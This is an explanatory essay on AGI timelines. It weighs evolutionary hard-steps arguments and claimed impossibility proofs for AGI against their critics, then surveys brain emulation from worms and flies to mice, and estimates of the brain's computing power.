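Intelligent observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other branches of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, is evidence that the ability isn't very hard to evolve.

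The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If getting from a worm's nervous system to this kind of intelligence took a one-in-a-trillion accident, it would be very strange for it to have happened several times on one planet.

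Convergent evolution is evidence about only part of the route to human intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from their common ancestor, so if neurons took extraordinary luck to evolve, they all benefited from the same luck. (Some biologists have since argued that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, but others dispute this.) The ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made intelligence possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor. Unless engineers' models of neurons leave out something important, this gap matters less for AI, because engineers can already simulate neurons.

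It is also uncertain how hard it is to get from crow intelligence to human intelligence, because no other living species has reached the human level. That isn't strong evidence that the step is hard, since the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans are the only surviving hominids, and Shulman and Bostrom attribute the extinction of the others to us. The intelligence of crows and octopuses may also be of a kind that doesn't extend to human abilities, much as a chess program can beat everyone at chess without being a step toward general intelligence.

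The physicist Brandon Carter asked what history would look like if intelligence required several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet can support life. Shulman and Bostrom explain the mathematics with an example from Robin Hanson. People each have an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. For them, a lock that would normally take 100 hours takes about as long as one that would normally take ten, because they had to open all five within the hour. The hard locks open at roughly even intervals, and the time left at the end is similar to those intervals.

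The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*, so among Earth-like planets where intelligence appears in time, the share where it appears as early as it did here is about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. That is roughly one in five for seven steps, but about one in three billion for a hundred, so our history is unlikely to have included dozens of hard steps. It is also unlikely to have included more than one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six million years ago, because seven hard steps would typically be some 700 million years apart.

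Even a few steps can be arbitrarily hard, and the timing doesn't show how hard each one was. Carter thought that intelligence was probably rare. If it usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet.

The biological evidence gives the evolutionary argument moderate support, mostly for the stretch of evolution after nervous systems appeared. But it doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive, because "before too long" appears only in the steps about engineers. Rejecting step 2 wouldn't show that AGI is centuries away either, because what is hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers. Engineers built a radio within about a decade of Heinrich Hertz's experiments with radio waves, though evolution hasn't produced one in about four billion years.

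### A proof about learning from human behavior

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is computation and that a machine could reproduce it in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can do this in practice by training a machine on human behavior, because the problem is intractable, meaning that the time or other resources required grow so quickly with the size of the problem that computers could solve only small cases. Specifically, they claim it is NP-hard, and computer scientists almost universally assume that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

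They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. A string of *n* bits describes each situation *s*, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviors. *Bₛ* contains the behaviors that a person might show in situation *s*. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a limit *K*, for which

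Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat this rate by a margin ε(*n*), which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is also not too tiny.

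Her other conditions are generous too. The data contain no errors, she can use any method anyone might ever invent, and a suitable program definitely exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

The proof compares Ingenia's problem with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits *x* with a single bit *y*. There is a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The argument then goes as follows:

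1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for solving her problem.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its examples to her method, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the behavior.
3. Run the method several times, test the resulting programs on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

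This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So Ingenia can't have a fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues call existing AI systems "decoys" and conclude that any system built in "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. But if their proof applied to human behavior, this way of building AGI would in practice never work, even with centuries of progress in computing. Suppose the computation required grew as 2ⁿ, where n is the length of a situation in bits. Each doubling of computing power would then allow situations only one bit longer. A century of doublings every two years would add 50 bits, or about six characters of text.

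### The gap in the proof

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the mistake in the proof's assumption about *D*. The proof starts with *D* as the distribution of human behavior, but by step 2 *D* can be any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. A method that learns human behavior might fail on Hirahara's puzzles, which would make the answers in step 4 unreliable. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every such distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

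To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks had learned to do it by 2012. The proof would even show that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

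Human behavior is highly structured. A distribution of human chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess. Learning systems also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others, and a system with the right biases can learn things that a blind search would never find. A sound proof would have to define human-like behavior mathematically and then show that no learning system has suitable biases.

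A defender of the proof might reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to learn from examples, such as the scrambling used in cryptography. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such algorithms. Learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that a machine can learn to be human-like, and he thinks someone could conceivably repair the proof.

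Van Rooij has emphasized that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak, because it still allows cryptographic scrambling that nobody has shown to be part of human behavior. In later work, van Rooij's group has continued to treat the theorem as established. It argues that abilities such as reasoning and communication can deal with an unlimited range of situations, and that careful tests or even common-sense questions reveal current systems to be decoys. But an unlimited range can still be easy to learn if it has enough structure, as with addition, where one short program solves infinitely many problems.

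There is also direct evidence against applying the theorem to human behavior. To meet the theorem's standard, a machine only has to do slightly better than chance. A language model chooses the next word from tens of thousands of candidates, and it does far better than chance at picking one that a person might have written. Yet van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail even this standard. They could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations become ever more complex, but then it doesn't rule out success at the level of complexity that people face.

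Another problem for the proof is that children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, presumably because they inherit suitable biases. Ingenia is allowed to use any method, so the proof would need to show why she couldn't build in similar biases.

Finally, AGI doesn't have to be human-like. A machine could do a lawyer's or an engineer's work well without behaving as people do. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that AGI will never be built, or that it is centuries rather than decades away.

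### Complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend a thesis from their 2022 book, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They argue that computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that nobody can make an adequate model of human intelligence. They are materialists about the mind, and they don't think that computers are too slow.

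They say this is because a human being is a complex system in a technical sense. Such a system has parts that depend on one another, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and behaves differently in different contexts. It is also non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over many cases don't tell you what will happen in one case over time.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round on average, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Over many rounds, almost everyone loses nearly everything, but a few players become so rich that the average still rises.

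The usual theory guarantees that a neural network will do about as well on new examples as on its training examples, but only when both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations from different distributions, so the guarantee never applies.

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the argument that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is physical. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. They point out that this is a conjecture, and that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state for every particle in a brain. They are right, but their objection applies only to emulating the brain atom by atom, which nobody proposes.

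William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed their book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He points out that when they say mathematics "cannot" model complex systems, they might mean either that nobody knows how to do it at present or that no possible mathematics could do it. Their conclusion requires the second, stronger claim, but their evidence is about existing methods.

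In his work on the halting problem, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He showed that assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say they have this kind of impossibility in mind, but Rapaport points out that they give no comparable proof. Instead, they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would ever come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus. The 2026 paper doesn't give a proof either. It discusses whether learning systems can acquire models that stay reliable as conditions keep changing, but its only answer is to "remain confident" that they can't.

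Rapaport's more damaging objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. A self-driving car is useful if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even without a mathematical proof that it is safe. A hot-air balloon pilot doesn't need a description of every atom in the balloon. People also get by with incomplete and partly mistaken ideas about the world, so it is unfair to demand more of a machine meant to match them.

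Landgrebe and Smith agree that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. So at least one physical system, the brain, copes with an unpredictable world without a perfect model of it. They would say that nobody can model whatever makes this possible. But engineers don't have to write down what a neural network learns, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models mostly get syntax right.

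Their point about changing distributions is correct, but the lack of a guarantee means only that a system might fail in new situations, not that it will. They predict that machines will be unable to handle text sequences absent from their training material. Yet they acknowledge that models achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to exclude training material, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction.

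If their argument worked, no machine that runs algorithms would ever achieve AGI. According to Rapaport, they have shown at most that statistical learning with neural networks won't be enough on its own. He compares them to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He suggested in 2024 that AGI might require combining neural networks with other methods, such as explicitly programmed common sense. If he is right, AGI has to wait until that combination works, which could take a few years or much longer. Neither he nor his opponents offer an estimate.

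## How far brain emulation has come

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can model a brain well enough to reproduce its intelligence, but a small number of neuroscientists and engineers are trying. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Emulating a human brain would confirm Chalmers's emulation argument and would be one way to build AGI, so optimists and skeptics both cite the state of the field as evidence about timelines. Optimists point to a simulated fruit fly that walks, while skeptics note that nobody has convincingly emulated a worm with about 300 neurons in the forty years since scientists mapped its wiring.

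Emulation is different from imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could learn to write in the author's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the author's brain would contain the memory itself, or would report that it had none.

### The steps

Researchers have to record a brain's activity before they scan it, because scanning destroys it. The whole process goes roughly as follows:

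1. **Record the activity.** The usual method is calcium imaging. Researchers genetically modify an animal so that its neurons glow when they are active, and film them through a microscope. Most such films run at 1 to 30 frames per second, too slow to catch every pulse.
2. **Scan the structure.** After the animal's death, researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
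3. **Trace the wiring.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which they call proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
4. **Work out how each part behaves.** Modelers choose equations for the neurons and synapses, then adjust the numbers in them until the model's activity matches the recordings.
5. **Run the model in a body.** The body can be simulated or robotic. Its movements change what the model senses next, as they would for an animal.

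The most common equation for a neuron is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, I is the combined effect of incoming signals, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into many compartments and calculate the electric currents in each.

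### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a workshop in Oxford the year before, sets out a detailed plan for emulating a human brain. It argues that builders would need a list of the brain's small parts and the rules by which each part responds to the others, but wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces thought.

Brain emulation requires a level of detail below which modelers can safely summarize. Someone can emulate an old computer by keeping track of the bits in its memory, without simulating the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids don't allow this shortcut, because the smallest movements affect the largest ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that if brains don't allow it either, emulation is infeasible.

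*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated. For most of them, it estimates the computing power that a human emulation would need and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. It gives two sets of dates, one extrapolated from the price of ordinary computers and the other from the progress of supercomputers.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
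|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the chemicals of metabolism and signaling | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The figure for level 5, for example, assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations to update each one, and 10,000 updates a second, for a total of 10²² operations a second. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

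A budget of $1 billion would bring the dates forward by about 19 years for ordinary computers and 11 for supercomputers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

These dates show only when hardware could run the model if somebody already had one. Even so, the supercomputer column was too optimistic about cost. Frontier, the first publicly announced supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. But the worm shows that computing power isn't what has held emulation back.

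### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimeter long. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work in which they used colored pens to trace neurons through printed microscope pictures. The diagram combines parts of five animals and includes about 5,000 chemical synapses.

Any modern home computer could run a model of 300 neurons, but the existing worm models do very little. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, compares the field to a disappointing zoo "where even the worm can't really crawl". OpenWorm, a largely volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm with basic movement, but its nervous system sends signals to the body and gets none back. BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, does get feedback from its surroundings. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and zigzags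 toward a source of simulated chemicals, as a real worm would toward food. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, search in patterns when food runs out, and sleep.

The worm's wiring diagram is a poor guide to which neurons affect which. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those predicted from the diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one type of these chemicals, and no model of the worm includes them. By some counts, 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can also vary between two worms of the same age and sex.

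Recordings also fall short of what modelers need. The best capture about 150 neurons at once, or half the worm's nervous system. Another group trained artificial networks to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings of 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The predictions held up for about 20 seconds. Extending them to about two minutes would take recordings of an estimated 8,400 worms.

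The lack of a worm emulation after forty years does not show that emulating larger brains is hopeless, though critics argue that it does. For most of that time, nobody could record from many of the worm's neurons at once, or switch chosen neurons on and off with light, a technique that scientists first used in worms in 2005. The effort has also been tiny, with about 125 people on OpenWorm's list of contributors after a decade. But the worm is good evidence against expecting an emulation to follow soon after a wiring diagram.

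### Fish and flies

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can film nearly its whole brain. In 2025, a team at Google and its partners released two hours of recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other sights. They also set a public challenge to predict the neurons' activity from their earlier activity. Models do this reasonably well a moment ahead but worse over longer periods. The team is also mapping the same fish's wiring, which will let modelers compare structure and activity in one animal. Another group built simZFish, a simplified model of the circuit that keeps a larva in place in a current. The group put the model in a robot, which held its position in moving water using only vision.

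Emulation has come furthest with the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading the diagram took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons, all using the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a constant that was the same for the whole brain, and made it positive if the sending neuron excites other cells or negative if it inhibits them. They fitted only that constant, choosing it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

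The model then predicted which other neurons take part in feeding when a fly tastes sugar, water or something bitter, and which take part in cleaning its antennae. The researchers compared these predictions with experiments in which they or others had recorded neurons in real flies, silenced them, or switched them on with light. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions were correct. One prediction, that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, was new to science.

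This result is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that wiring alone explains a good deal of how a fly behaves. But feeding and grooming are short, fairly automatic responses, and biologists already understood parts of both circuits. The model also has no body, its synapses never change, and its neurons, unlike real ones, are silent until someone stimulates them.

According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons in March 2026 that makes a simulated body walk, turn and groom. The model can't learn or remember anything. The article gives its behavioral accuracy as 91%, but this is probably Shiu's score for feeding and grooming, not a measure of how well the simulated fly walks.

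In September 2026, the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and other partners released a newer map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, 2026). The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and carries commands from the brain to the body. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of proofreading, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). Within two days of publication, a graduate student working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had connected the map to a fly in the video game Minecraft.

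Many similar demonstrations followed, including a fly that played Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026) examined them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most of those whose code he could locate didn't run the full loop from sensing to moving. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of its eyes. In some other projects, a separately trained program produced most of the behavior and the fly's wiring was irrelevant. Mineault writes that a full loop through an intact connectome remains a research problem. His findings are a reason to be cautious about Eon's fly as well, until someone shows how much of its walking comes from the wiring.

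### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows how many synapses connect one neuron to another. As Mineault explains, it doesn't show how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or the neurons' electrical properties. Shiu's model uses the same guessed values for every neuron and synapse.

Modelers can try to infer the missing numbers from recordings, but Schons estimates that a detailed model of a single neuron has up to 50,000 adjustable numbers. Different settings can produce the same activity, much as many pairs of numbers add up to ten. A model can therefore match every recording but get the mechanism wrong, and it may then fail in situations nobody recorded. Switching neurons on and off helps rule out wrong settings, so researchers want far more of these experiments.

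Brains also use slow chemical signals. Dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptides alter how whole groups of neurons respond, for seconds or hours, and affect hunger, sleep and mood. Electron microscope pictures show little about these signals. Other brain cells, called glia, mainly support neurons but may also affect their signals. Current models mostly leave these out, and nobody knows how much that matters.

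The most serious omission for AGI is learning. A model with fixed synapses can't form lasting memories, so a human emulation of that kind might be able to answer a question but couldn't learn a new job.

Flies may also be unusually easy to emulate. Their brains are very similar from one fly to the next, and much of their behavior depends on wiring they are born with. Learning plays a much larger part in a mammal's cortex, so a method that predicts how a fly feeds may not work nearly as well on a mouse.

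### Rodents, and the Blue Brain Project

The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain covers one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The MICrONS consortium published the map in 2025. Before mapping the tissue, it recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what a neuron does with how it is connected. The project cost about $100 million. By January 2025, proofreaders had checked the long output fibers of only about 1,700 neurons.

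The best-known attempt to emulate a mammal's brain, the Blue Brain Project, began in Switzerland in 2005 with the aim of building a digital rodent brain. Its founder, Henry Markram, told a TED conference in 2009 that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which had related goals, began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion for a decade. It ended in 2023 without emulating a human or mouse brain.

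Blue Brain did produce a very detailed model of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons (about 2% of those in a rat's brain) and 14.2 billion synapses. Because nobody had mapped the real connections, the team generated them. They placed 60 types of neuron at realistic densities, gave them shapes copied from real cells, let them connect wherever their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the numbers matched measurements from real tissue. The model's activity resembled that of a living rat in several ways, and it reproduced some laboratory experiments.

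The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this gives a brain realistic connections only "in the statistical sense". The objection is serious, because what a particular rat knows presumably depends on which neurons connect to which, and a model with the right averages but the wrong connections would lack that knowledge. Schons is less critical, writing that the project produced useful tools and data but that several of its goals proved harder than expected. The project's main mistake was to build the model before the data existed. Researchers now have much better data for small brains, though not yet for a rat's.

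### From fly to mouse to human

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Figures from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues show how much harder each step is.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 450 mm³ | about 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images for a full map | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
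| Largest wiring map | Whole brain | 0.2% | 0.00007% |
| Most neurons in one recording | About 1% | 1 to 2% | Hundreds of cells |

The human map comes from a cubic millimeter of cortex that surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images take up 1.4 million gigabytes. The first release included just 104 proofread cells, and each took an expert more than three and a half hours.

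Proofreading matters because small errors add up. Suppose that software loses track of a neuron in only one slice out of 100,000. If each slice is 40 nanometers thick, a fiber one centimeter long crosses about 250,000 of them, so the software would lose it two or three times. That error rate wouldn't matter much for a fly's short neurons, but it would for many human ones.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to $214 for the fly and $100 for the zebrafish, in today's money. Mouse neurons still cost about $1,000 each to map because they are larger and more complicated. Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. At ten cents per neuron, the human connectome would cost $8.6 billion, about as much as the Human Genome Project.

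AI is taking over the proofreading, which makes ten cents more plausible. A 2023 study for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take around 100,000 person-years of human labor. Schons calculates that newer Google software makes proofreading 84 times faster, which would cut this to about 1,200 person-years. He thinks a first mouse connectome could cost $200 million to $300 million if proofreading becomes almost fully automatic. A human connectome at the same speed would still take well over a million person-years. It would also need about 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, unless a faster kind of microscope replaces them.

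Recording brain activity is harder than mapping a brain. Researchers can spend years examining a dead brain under a microscope, but they have to image a living one while it works, and light scatters after passing through about a millimeter of tissue. On current trends, recording a whole mouse brain at the level of single neurons is decades away. Schons writes that doing the same for a human brain is centuries away, if it is possible at all, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be feasible.

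Researchers hope to get around this by predicting a neuron's behavior from its appearance. They would train AI on pieces of brain for which they have both a recording and a map, much as speech-recognition software learns from audio paired with text. The idea has some support, since Simone Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in a mouse's cortex predicts its strength. But nobody has shown that the method works for a whole circuit, and every plan for a human emulation now depends on something like it.

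Researchers can already run a crude model with as many neurons as a human brain. Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, using MRI scans of Feng's own brain to estimate how strongly its regions connect. Simulating five minutes took about ten hours, mostly because of the time spent moving data between chips. The model's activity correlated with scans of Feng's brain. But an MRI scan can't show individual neurons, so the model contains none of the actual wiring between Feng's neurons. Like Blue Brain's rat model, it doesn't reproduce any particular individual's brain.

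### Dates for a human emulation

Schons thinks a well-funded project could emulate an insect's brain faithfully in three to eight years for about $100 million. His optimistic dates are the mid-2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human, if the intermediate steps get generous funding and nothing major goes wrong. His more conservative estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which puts a human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

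Schons's optimistic date, the late 2040s, is close to the one Sandberg and Bostrom gave in 2008, but they extrapolated computing power, while he mostly extrapolates the cost of brain data. His date looks too early without a great deal of help from AI. It would require predicting activity from structure, which nobody has demonstrated, and then scaling up more than a thousandfold from mouse to human in little more than a decade. The second half of the century is more plausible at the pace of recent research, though even that could be too soon if the missing chemistry turns out to be essential.

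An emulation might also not count as AGI at first. Under the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, machines must do every task more cheaply than human workers. An emulated engineer who needed 14,000 chips and took ten hours to do five minutes of work would fall far short of that standard.

### Why a slow route doesn't mean a long wait

Even if emulating a human brain is at least forty years away, AGI could arrive sooner by another route. AGI would have to wait for emulation only if emulation were the only way to build it.

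Suppose there is a 5% chance of AGI through brain emulation by 2050, and a 50% chance through other kinds of AI. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.50), or 52.5%. Someone who then learns that emulation is impossible before 2050 should lower this estimate only to 50%. With other numbers, the drop will also be small whenever emulation is much slower than the other routes.

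So far, the other routes to human-level AI haven't needed the knowledge of the brain that emulation requires, so the forty years without a working emulation of the worm aren't a bad sign for them. Schons writes that language models already do better than people at many cognitive tasks, even though nobody can yet emulate a worm.

Brain emulation matters more to someone who expects current AI methods to stall. It gives them a separate reason to expect human-level AI eventually, since progress depends on microscopes, recordings and money rather than on a new theory of intelligence. That supports a meaningful chance of human-level AI by around the end of the century even if every other approach fails, though the chance is hard to estimate while so much about the brain's chemistry remains unknown.

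Many people expect AI to reach human level before brain emulation does, and then to speed up emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom already mentioned in 2008 that AI might overtake emulation. They also thought emulation had the advantage of a well-defined goal, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success.

AI is already speeding up parts of the work. In 2022, tracing the neurons in a scan of a whole mouse brain would have taken 1,000 graphics chips 226 years. By 2025, better software and chips had cut this to one or two years. More capable AI could write the simulation software, plan the experiments and perhaps learn to predict a brain's activity from its structure. Imaging brains under microscopes and experimenting on living animals would still take time, at least until AI found better methods.

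If this view is right, human emulation could come well before the dates Schons gives. But it would come early because AGI, or something close to it, already existed, so the faster schedule isn't a reason to expect AGI sooner.

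## Estimates based on the brain's computing power

AI developers might need a computer about as powerful as the brain, even though they don't need a map of it. Computing power has grown fairly steadily for decades, so a forecaster who knew how much is needed to do what the brain does could estimate when computers would have enough. Several of the best-known AGI forecasts start this way.

These estimates usually express computing power in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

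### From neurons to FLOP/s

The most common method counts the signals that pass through synapses:

FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, used these ranges:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
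| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The high total is 10,000 times the low one. A factor of ten comes from uncertainty about the number of synapses, which nobody has counted in a whole human brain. Synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

Another factor of ten comes from how often neurons fire. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates used about that rate for the whole brain. But most neurons fire far less often, and recordings tend to pick out the active ones. Carlsmith based his estimate of the average rate mainly on the brain's energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex fired an average of 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

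The largest uncertainty is how much arithmetic it takes to model each signal. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. In a real synapse, the effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for this. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for any missed details.

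The calculation also assumes that a synapse requires no computation while no signal is passing through it. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one operation per update. The calculation leaves out the operations needed to determine when each neuron fires. For 100 billion neurons, these add roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with a very simple neuron model and 10¹⁷ with the more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

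After talking to more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures.

He estimates how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks could do the same job as the steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

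### How complicated is one neuron?

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial network to imitate a very detailed computer model of a single neuron from a rat's cortex. They fed random signals to the model's synapses and trained the network to predict the model's voltage and the timing of its pulses to the millisecond.

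The network needed seven layers, with 128 channels in each. Removing the NMDA receptors from the model neuron made a network with a single hidden layer enough. The response of these receptors depends on the voltage around them, so signals that arrive close together on the same branch can have a much larger effect than they would separately.

Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate per neuron, 100 billion neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about two million times his central estimate for the whole brain.

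Later research is mixed. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the accuracy of Beniaguev's network barely improved beyond four layers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, however, reports that human neurons are harder for such networks to imitate than rat neurons, partly because their branches are larger and more complex.

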